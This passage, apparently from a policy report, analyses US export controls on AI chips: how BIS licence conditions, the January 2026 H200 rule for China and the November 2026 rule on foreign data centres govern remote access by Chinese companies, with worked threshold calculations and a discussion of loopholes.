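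The licensing system makes *V* larger. Because BIS generally limits a licence to the quantity on a purchase order, an operator that expands over several years needs a new licence for each order. Withholding support gives less leverage, since anyone can download software that a manufacturer publishes openly. But the operator may need a separate licence for controlled maintenance technology, and the manufacturer can refuse to repair the operator's servers.

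Megaspeed is an example of a company losing supply. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore company and six others to the Entity List over concerns about chip diversion, according to Pereira, in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. American companies, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell Megaspeed technology, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The listing is an administrative decision that did not require a court to find that Megaspeed had diverted anything.

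But once BIS carries out the threat and cuts off a company's access to new chips, the company has much less reason to obey the conditions on the chips it already has, and may earn more by renting them to whoever will pay. BIS can reduce this problem by offering the company a way to regain access, since it can authorise individual transactions that a denial order would otherwise prohibit.

### An example: a cloud company breaks its promise

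Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 H100s from a server builder in Taiwan. The builder applies for a licence, names the cloud company as consignee and end user, and describes the use as renting computing power to businesses in Southeast Asia. BIS approves on the condition that the cloud company gives no access to a certain developer in Shanghai. The builder passes the condition on in writing, the cloud company signs an acknowledgement, and the first 1,200 chips arrive.

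A year later the cloud company rents 500 of them to the Shanghai developer, its only Chinese customer. This is too little computing power to trigger the November 2026 rule on data centres, and the rental isn't an export on the reasoning of the 2009 letter. The company could at least argue that it had done nothing wrong if the licence didn't include the condition. Because it does, the company breaks the licence as soon as the developer gets access, and has probably also broken its duty to report a change of plan.

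The builder has done nothing wrong so far, as long as it passed on the condition and didn't know about the rental. Then one of its engineers sees the developer's name on a repair request. If the builder keeps servicing those 500 chips, it commits a violation of its own. It would also be reckless to ship the remaining 800 when it has reason to think they will be used the same way.

The builder's position is worse if the cloud company had already made its deal with the developer when the builder applied. The description of the customers was then false, so the licence was never valid. Even if the builder was honest, it has shipped 1,200 chips without a valid licence.

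BIS revokes what is left of the licence and orders back any chips still in transit. It fines the cloud company, which has no American assets and doesn't pay. It also issues a denial order that cuts the company off from the next generation of hardware. The 1,200 chips are still running in Malaysia. The Shanghai developer was not a party to the licence, and if its training run has finished, it has already downloaded the model.

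## Conditions written to control who uses the chips

BIS usually does not know who rents AI chips from an operator, although the operator does. Since 2024 BIS has written several sets of terms to narrow that gap. They require operators to describe their customers and refuse some of them, and the earlier versions also required regular reports.

### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User programme to data centres. Under the programme, BIS vets a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship eligible goods to it without a licence for each order. Data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence could seek approval, except those in Country Group D:5.

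BIS approved the operator itself instead of the exporter, and the approval letter set out what the operator had to do.

In its application, the operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. It also had to disclose its dealings with organisations on U.S. restriction lists, describe its physical and network security, and estimate how much compute each kind of use would need. Officials could compare this estimate with the order. If an operator wanted 20,000 chips but its stated uses needed 3,000, they could ask what the rest were for. The host government also had to assure the U.S. government that the technology would stay safe and secure.

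BIS left the exact conditions to be set in each letter but gave examples. An operator might have to bar anyone working for an organisation on the Entity List, admit U.S. inspectors, or keep the computing power it sold to "entities or countries of concern" below a set threshold. The operator could move chips between its own approved sites but could not pass them to another company in the same country.

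Every six months the operator had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, an account of how it was using its compute, and a list of its current customers and what each one did. BIS could also review the records on site. BIS would have learned far more this way than from a buyer's promise at the time of sale. But the programme was voluntary, and BIS expected only about ten applications.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's security terms

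The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made many of these examples standard requirements. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the text, which covers where operators could put chips, what they could do with them and how they had to guard them.

A company from a list of favoured countries could get a single approval to build data centres in many places. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one unlisted country. A company with 100,000 identical chips could therefore place 25,000 outside the listed countries but only 7,000 in a single unlisted country, so it would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

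Approved operators also needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside the favoured countries, or to rent out chips for such training to companies from outside those countries. They could still rent out chips for running models. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States, which partly answers the complaint that it was stricter with foreign clouds than with American ones.

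The security terms required an outside assessor to certify each year that the data centre met a demanding U.S. government security standard. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intruder alarm with a 15-minute response time. If chips disappeared in transit, the operator had to tell BIS within 30 days.

Every February and August, the operator also had to report to BIS how many chips it had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or resold at each facility. BIS could have compared these counts with suppliers' sales to spot batches that had been sold but not installed.

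No operator ever had to meet these terms. According to the *advanced compute resources* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with the main security paragraphs. Before either period ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The January 2026 rule for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that lets it consider licence applications on their merits if the exporter certifies the following terms.

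| Term | Who does what | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | The exporter reports the chip's specifications and explains any changes since launch | Whether the chip is weak enough to qualify |
| American supply | The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay U.S. orders or take factory capacity from them | The exporter's supply data |
| 50 per cent cap | The exporter compares its shipments to China and Macau with those to U.S. customers | How much of this computing power has gone to each |
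| Laboratory test | An independent U.S. laboratory checks a sample from each shipment | Whether the chips match the application |
| Barred users | The exporter confirms that no military, weapons or Entity List user will buy the chips or use them remotely | That the exporter has said so |
| KYC checks | The buyer describes its screening, and the exporter forwards the description | How the buyer intends to screen customers |
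| Remote users | The exporter obtains a list of intended cloud customers from eight places | Those customers' names |
| Trained models | The exporter verifies that a buyer renting out chips will limit who gets models trained on them | That the exporter has checked |
| Physical security | The exporter describes how the buyer protects the site | The buyer's stated precautions |

An exporter can also qualify by promising to supply the certificate before the chips leave the country, so BIS can approve a sale before seeing the list of remote customers.

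The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments to China from a third country and for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. So a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Malaysia, where American officials may find it easier to inspect them.

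### Limits on the chips

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and also fall below a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies comfortably, since it computes at the same speed as the H100. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures. Nvidia's B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

The rule's introduction describes the 50 per cent cap in terms of units shipped, but the regulation measures it in total TPP. For a single model of chip, both measures give the same limit. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s by the time of the application, China and Macau can receive up to 400,000. The cap also discourages manufacturers from designing a chip just for China, as Nvidia has done, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

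This cap is a ratio, so the amount China may buy rises with American sales. It also doesn't prevent one Chinese buyer from taking the whole allowance. A national cap is therefore a crude tool if the main concern is, as Harithas argued, that a single laboratory could gather enough chips to keep up with American laboratories.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The test can detect chips that are more powerful than the exporter declared, but it can't identify who will use them.

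### Limits on the users

The rule lets a Chinese cloud provider rent the chips to any Chinese company, such as a start-up in Shanghai, that is not on the Entity List, a military or military-intelligence user, or otherwise barred. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how current the lists are. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

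The terms don't mention the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, so BIS could approve sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on it. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

BIS says in its introduction to the rule that buyers must use "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the regulation itself requires only a description of them. It doesn't specify what evidence of identity a cloud provider should demand, how far up the chain of ownership to look or how often to check again. BIS can reject a weak description, but the rule contains no standard by which outsiders can judge what BIS accepts.

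The list of remote users covers customers located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. It includes only "intended" customers, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, although a large cloud provider gains and loses customers all the time. The general duty to report material changes may require an update when an important customer arrives, but it would be strange to read it as covering every new account. The list also covers only customers who rent computing power directly, so someone who uses a finished model through an app probably doesn't count.

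The most unusual term concerns a trained model's weights, the parameters that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, so controlling the chip after training does little to control the model. If the buyer rents out chips, the exporter must verify an undertaking that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also verify an undertaking that they won't give barred organisations access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". If Alibaba trained a chatbot on licensed H200s and a weapons laboratory on the Entity List opened an account, Alibaba would break the second undertaking.

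It is unclear what this means for models that developers publish for anyone to download, as Alibaba often does. The AI Diffusion Rule expressly exempted intentional publication of weights, but the January terms do not. Read literally, they would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on its licensed chips, because the company can't name everyone who might download it. BIS may have dealt with the problem in individual licences. The restriction applies only where the buyer rents out computing power, so a developer that keeps all its chips for its own use avoids it.

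BIS gets much less information after delivery than under the 2024 programme. The rule does not require regular customer reports and gives BIS no express right to inspect sites. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, and it can add further duties to a licence.

### The approvals for the Gulf

The published terms for two large approvals in the Gulf are much less detailed. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department authorised exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia on 19 November 2025. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about fifteen times the number of Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly rented in Indonesia.

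The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It does not say what the companies must report, whether they may serve Chinese customers or who will inspect their sites. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals.

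The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours building more AI infrastructure in the region, suggested publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. The argument is practical as well as about accountability, because a company planning a data centre there would want to know what security to build before it spent the money.

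### Had BIS left foreign clouds alone?

In May 2026 Tan wrote that BIS could restrict foreign cloud services by putting conditions on chip exports, but that it had not historically used this power. Taken literally, the second claim is too broad. BIS's 2009 letter on cloud computing dealt with computers whose export terms already barred certain nationals from using them over a network. The January 2026 rule also required Chinese buyers to keep barred organisations off their H200s.

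But Tan's main concern was data centres in third countries that rent to ordinary Chinese companies, and the claim is mostly right about those. The January rule covers data centres in China, and it allows most Chinese companies to use them. The 2024 programme included a cap on the computing power sold to countries of concern, but only as a possible condition for operators that volunteered. The Gulf approvals could be an exception, because they went to companies outside China and a limit on Chinese customers would be an obvious security requirement. But nobody outside the process can tell whether the approvals include such a limit without seeing the terms.

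Tan probably overstates how much BIS could have done with conditions alone. One of the article's examples is a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Under the rules BIS was enforcing at the time, a Japanese company with no Chinese parent generally didn't need a licence to receive those chips, so BIS had no licence to attach a condition to. The same was true of most data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS would first have had to require licences for them.

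### What confidentiality hides

The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps licensing information confidential, for good reason. An application can show a company's prices, its customers and how it guards its buildings, which would interest competitors and thieves.

But confidentiality makes it hard to judge the policy. Outsiders can read the January rule but can't tell whether BIS added reporting duties to a particular licence, accepted a vague account of a buyer's screening, or gave Alibaba and Tencent the same terms. If no breach becomes public, buyers may be complying, BIS may not be looking, or BIS may have dealt with a breach privately. The secrecy also weakens any confident claim about what BIS has never done, including Tan's.

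Congress sees more licensing information than the public does. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had given lawmakers a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Act to publish licensing records for AI chips bound for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

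The records show that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved about 880,000, roughly a quarter. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025, before the January rule existed, and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Baidu could buy 43,000 chips and BYD could buy 4,000.

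The number 75,000 appears in seven of these nine approvals. It looks like a ceiling on what one supplier could sell to one buyer, though the January rule contains no such limit. If it was a ceiling, BIS was restraining the concentration of chips, which the national cap does not address, and the public learned of this only through Mast's disclosure.

The disclosure also raised questions about how carefully BIS vets buyers. The committee says Nvidia's requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", an allegation that no court has tested. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. Such ties would not necessarily have barred a buyer while BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies was suspended,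 but a case-by-case review should still pick them up as a warning sign. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

### How many chips arrived

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The tables Mast released, dated 11 May, still list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

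The first sizeable deliveries were reported in August. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s. The combined 20,000 is about 2 per cent of the number BIS had approved for all buyers. EconoTimes later cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences.

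Much of the shortfall seems to be due to the Chinese government, which has pushed technology companies towards domestic chips. Tan describes its response to the H200 offer as lukewarm. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that favours only users in China and Macau, unless the chips were to go to Hong Kong or BIS had approved them under its stricter policy. James also puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which doesn't match the 75,000 per supplier in the House records.

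Few deliveries have been confirmed, so the January terms have barely been tested in practice. BIS has had few licensed chips in China to check, and Chinese cloud companies have had few to rent out.

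## The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

The January 2026 terms dealt with chips going to China, but many Chinese companies were renting theirs from data centres in third countries, most of which had needed no licence to buy them. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes this. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to supply AI chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies a large amount of compute. (Strictly, it covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any D:5 country or Macau, though China is plainly the main target.)

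A licence condition binds only the parties to that licence. Section 744.24 is a standing requirement, so it also applies to companies that have never dealt with BIS, whether or not the original sale needed a licence. It is weaker than a condition in one respect, because it does not cover rentals below a fixed threshold, whereas BIS can write a condition that keeps one named developer off a single server.

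The new requirement also gives BIS more opportunities to set conditions. For example, a Japanese operator that wants to serve a large Chinese customer must now apply for permission, and BIS can attach conditions to that permission.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had ordered and written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship matters in practice because BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text it did not draft.

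The government also issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip that step (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then amend the rule, but it applies in the meantime. Companies often find ambiguities in a draft before it becomes law, but here they have had to look for them in a rule that already binds them.

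### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount of compute. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

Suppose a server builder ships 2,000 B200s to a Japanese cloud company. The builder needs a licence if the cloud company has announced that a Chinese developer will rent them all, but not if the cloud company says it will serve Japanese manufacturers and nothing suggests otherwise. The case is harder to judge if the cloud company has no track record, names no customers and orders far more chips than local demand would explain.

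The supplier may not know who the customers are, but the operator normally does. If the operator later moves the chips or puts them to a forbidden use, it becomes the party that needs a licence, even if the supplier honestly didn't know who the customers were.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access to compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it. If a Singapore cloud firm leases 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the data centre is providing access indirectly. The word "for" probably also covers a contractor in a third country that rents the chips and trains a model on the developer's behalf.

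According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers the chips, the computers that contain them, related products elsewhere on the control list, and the associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, when sold separately. The firm calls the control a "see-through" provision because a controlled chip is still covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign machine. There is no de minimis exemption, so the control applies however small the chip's share of the machine's value.

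### The threshold in chips

The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To see how many chips that is, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

- H100 (the main server version): 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the threshold.
- H200: the same number, because it computes at the same speed.
- AMD's MI325X: 12,000,000 ÷ 20,900 = 574.2, so the 575th chip crosses it.
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses it.

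The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the sparsity shortcut, which gives it a score of about 36,000 (4,500 × 8).

Nvidia's standard servers for these chips hold eight each, so a data centre can give Chinese customers at most 94 full servers of H100s or 41 of B200s. A 95th H100 server would bring the total to 760 chips, which draw about half a megawatt at full power. A cluster of that size is a substantial business for a small cloud company but tiny beside those that leading American developers use.

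A cluster exactly at the threshold would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain unpublished models trained with more operations than that. Dividing a cluster's TPP by 16 gives its theoretical speed at 16 bits, in trillions of operations a second. At the threshold, that speed is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 1.3 × 10^8 seconds.

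The threshold therefore covers customers far too small to train a model of that size in a reasonable time. Covering them makes more sense because the rule is also meant to limit running models, which takes much less compute than training them. A few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model or run many small experiments, too.

TPP measures processing speed, so the threshold appears to limit how much compute a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total. On that reading, a customer would need a licence to rent 800 H100s for a weekend but not to rent 750 for three years.

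### One customer or all of them?

The rule is less clear about whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its more detailed explanation refers to supplying "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 500 H100s in the same data centre, each would use about 7.9 million TPP, and together they would use about 15.8 million. The operator would need a licence if the threshold applies to their combined use, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

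A cautious operator would assume that it is a total. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau from the compute for everyone else. This is sensible on either reading. If a Chinese customer can draw on a shared pool of 5,000 chips, BIS could argue that the operator has given that customer access to all 5,000, even if the customer usually uses only 200.

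### Splitting an order between providers

The rule adds up compute across "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule defines these as sites whose network connections let them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A company that rents 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer at each of two linked sites has provided 800 and needs a licence.

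The rule does not add up a customer's rentals across unconnected providers. A developer in Shanghai could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten separate cloud companies, without taking any of them over the threshold. Even a single company with several sites could fall below the threshold if the sites really operate independently, because the test depends on the network, not on who owns the buildings.

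Splitting an order this way would often defeat its purpose if the customer wants to train a large model, because ordinary connections between distant data centres are much slower than the links inside one. If the customer connects the sites itself to train a single model, the sites also begin to resemble linked data centres. It is unclear whether the definition would then apply, since the providers may have no connection with one another and may not know what the customer is doing.

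Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites than training one, because each site can hold a complete copy and the copies don't need to communicate. A company can send each user's question to whichever copy is free. A model the size of GPT-3 needs five H100s just to hold its parameters, so the 757 chips that one data centre can provide could hold about 150 copies. The threshold is therefore a real obstacle to training a large model overseas, but a fairly weak one to running a service there through many small contracts.

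### INF Tech and Tencent

INF Tech reportedly rented Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent reportedly rented B200s through a Japanese provider. Both rentals were well above the threshold. The table uses the B200's score for both, although some Blackwell chips are faster. The last column shows how long the chips would take to perform 10^26 operations at their full theoretical 16-bit speed. Training runs usually reach half that speed or less, so they would take at least twice as long.

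| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the threshold | 12 million | 1 | 4.2 years |
| INF Tech, 2,300 chips | 82.8 million | 6.9 | 7 months |
| Tencent, 15,000 chips | 540 million | 45 | 5 weeks |

Both deals would need a licence if the chips were in one data centre or a group of linked data centres. INF Tech could have stayed below the threshold by spreading its chips over seven unconnected sites. Tencent would have needed 46 such sites, which would be impractical for a training run.

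The Tencent deal better shows what the rule adds, because BIS had no licence through which to set terms for it. Under the rule, the supplier needs a licence if it knows about a customer of that size, and the Japanese provider needs one if the customer arrives later. A second new rule also applies to INF Tech's provider, because any further chips it orders will go to Indonesia.

### When the customer arrives after the chips

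A data centre can buy its chips honestly and find a Chinese customer two years later. The rule covers this case because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move or change owners. If a data centre starts providing Chinese companies with compute above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence.

The rule also applies to second-hand chips. Suppose the first owner of 1,000 H100s in Osaka goes bankrupt and another Japanese company buys them at auction. The buyer has no contract with Nvidia and no BIS licence with conditions to obey, but it still needs a licence before it rents all the chips to a developer in Beijing.

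AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is close to the rule's practical effect but not quite how it works, because it does not cover small rentals or rentals from data centres in the United States.

The idea of a transfer without movement applies only if the chip is subject to the EAR. That is easy to establish for a chip delivered today, but harder for one that a Taiwanese factory made and delivered to a Japanese company in 2024, before U.S. jurisdiction over these chips became worldwide. BIS would presumably say that a new transfer falls under the rules in force when it happens. The owner could reply that U.S. law did not cover the chip at the time of purchase.

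### Services already running

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. AIAIAI.FYI gives the final date for those shipments as 21 December.

An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because breaking the EAR normally exposes a company to fines and sometimes to prosecution. The reason is probably that an operator continuing an old contract has not shipped or transferred anything since the rule took effect, so BIS has no new transaction to punish. BIS can still deny it more chips. If so, an operator that needs no more hardware could finish a five-year contract with a Chinese customer at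 little risk, but relying on this would be unwise because BIS might treat a renewal or an expansion as a new transfer.

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no general presumption for or against them. This favours renting chips over owning them. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary wants to buy chips, BIS presumes that it will refuse, but if the same subsidiary rents them from a Malaysian operator, BIS will consider the application on its merits. The difference may be justified, because an independent operator can cut off a customer, while a Chinese owner can't be expected to cut off its own access.

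BIS's approvals for China suggest that it would not reject a Chinese customer for being large. It allowed Nvidia to sell Tencent 75,000 H200s, which together have about 99 times the threshold TPP. But BIS approved those sales under a policy written for chips inside China, and B200s are too powerful to qualify under that policy, so it may take a different view of B200s in Japan.

### The exemption for recommender systems

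The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS's reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

The exemption lets data centres accept some very large and ordinary business. Chinese shopping and video companies have customers all over the world, and serving them from nearby is faster. Without the exemption, a Chinese retailer's product suggestions in Brazil could have needed US government permission.

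It is also the hardest part of section 744.24 to apply, because the same chips can recommend videos in the daytime and train a language model at night. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does both kinds of work. If it rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations, the operator has to be confident that ByteDance isn't using more than 757 of them for anything else. The operator can easily get a promise in the contract, but evidence would require some view of what the chips are doing. The boundary between the two kinds of work may also become less clear as companies build recommender systems out of large language models.

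Morrison Foerster lists the exemption's interaction with the 90-day deadline among the points that need care. An operator that has long served a Chinese retailer might believe the work is exempt and not apply, then learn after February that BIS disagrees.

### A licence for five countries

The rule's other main requirement depends only on where the chips are going, not on how many there are or who will use them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send a single H100 to a hospital in Malaysia, but not to a hospital in Japan.

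BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide system.

Suppliers don't need a licence under the five-country requirement to serve a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the transaction. Stan says the reports are monthly. The exclusion lets American cloud companies expand in Malaysia much more easily than their Malaysian competitors, but section 744.24 still applies to them. An American company still needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in its Malaysian data centre to a Chinese developer.

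This requirement lets BIS use licence conditions to govern local operators again. BIS can set terms on every licensed order from a Malaysian company, including terms much stricter than section 744.24. It could forbid the company to rent even one chip to a Chinese customer. It cannot do this in Japan if a data centre stays below the threshold, because that data centre needs no licence. A Chinese company looking for many small rentals would therefore do better to look outside the five countries.

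The choice of countries has drawn criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for it, and raises the possibility that better enforcement of the existing rules would have achieved as much. Without published evidence, a country can't easily tell what it would have to do to get off the list. The choice may still have been right, since some of the information may be secret or part of an investigation.

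According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), two Singapore ministries responded that they were asking companies how the rule would affect them, and that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised in May 2025 not to enforce. On the day it made that promise, BIS also issued three guidance documents on AI chips, which gave companies more checks to carry out, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

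The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement for chips, several related licence exceptions, and the control on model weights. Losing the control on weights matters for rentals because section 744.24 can stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train a large model, but doesn't control the model once it exists. If the company trains one before the February deadline, or on many small rentals, it can copy the weights to China and run the model on any chips it has there.

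BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over the chips, without which section 744.24 would not cover most of the chips in Japan. It also kept a licence exception for manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled items to trusted firms that turn them into finished products. The exception should be useful in Malaysia and Thailand, which have large electronics industries and where the chips themselves now require a licence.

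Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule affects data centres in most countries only if they have large Chinese customers. It burdens a cloud company in a country such as India or Poland much less, but it depends more on the company knowing who its customers are.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster's most serious criticism is that the rule makes "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS believes some of those projects broke the old rules, the companies that supplied the chips could face penalties for deals their lawyers had approved.

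BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence is already required to export advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. If a supplier sent 2,000 chips to an Indonesian operator that had bought them to fill an order from one Chinese customer, BIS could argue that the supplier had exported them for that customer and had needed a licence under the existing controls.

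There is a strong case that existing operators were not already breaking the law, given BIS's advice on cloud computing since 2009. The new rule also describes its restrictions as new. It invites existing operators to apply for permission to continue and gives them a 90-day transition, which would be strange if they had been breaking the law from the start. A supplier that helped disguise a Chinese purchase as a rental would be in a much worse position because of the deception.

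### The response so far

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act make the simplest argument for his position, that sales and rentals should face consistent rules.

The early commercial effect seems to have been large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, roughly ten times the value of the Tencent deal. Some of those contracts may only be waiting for a licence, so the figure could shrink considerably if BIS starts approving applications. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them overseas. This fits how the threshold works,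 since running a model is easier to split between small providers than training one, but it depends on the laboratories finding enough chips at home.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a licence decision under section 744.24, a lawsuit against the rule or a reply from BIS to Morrison Foerster's criticism. A lawsuit would be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. Morrison Foerster encourage companies to comment on the rule instead, particularly on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites. The comment period closes four weeks before existing operators need their licences, so many of them will have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

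## Checking what happens inside a foreign data centre

A licence condition deters an operator only if BIS has a fair chance of discovering a breach. In the earlier example, where an operator could serve a forbidden customer but risked losing its future supply of chips, cheating became profitable once the chance of discovery fell below 5 per cent.

Discovering a breach requires finding out who the customer is, where the chips are or what they are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, divides the problem the same way. Most tools establish only one of these facts. For example, a chip can be in the Malaysian data centre specified in its licence while a barred company rents it.

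### Who the customer is

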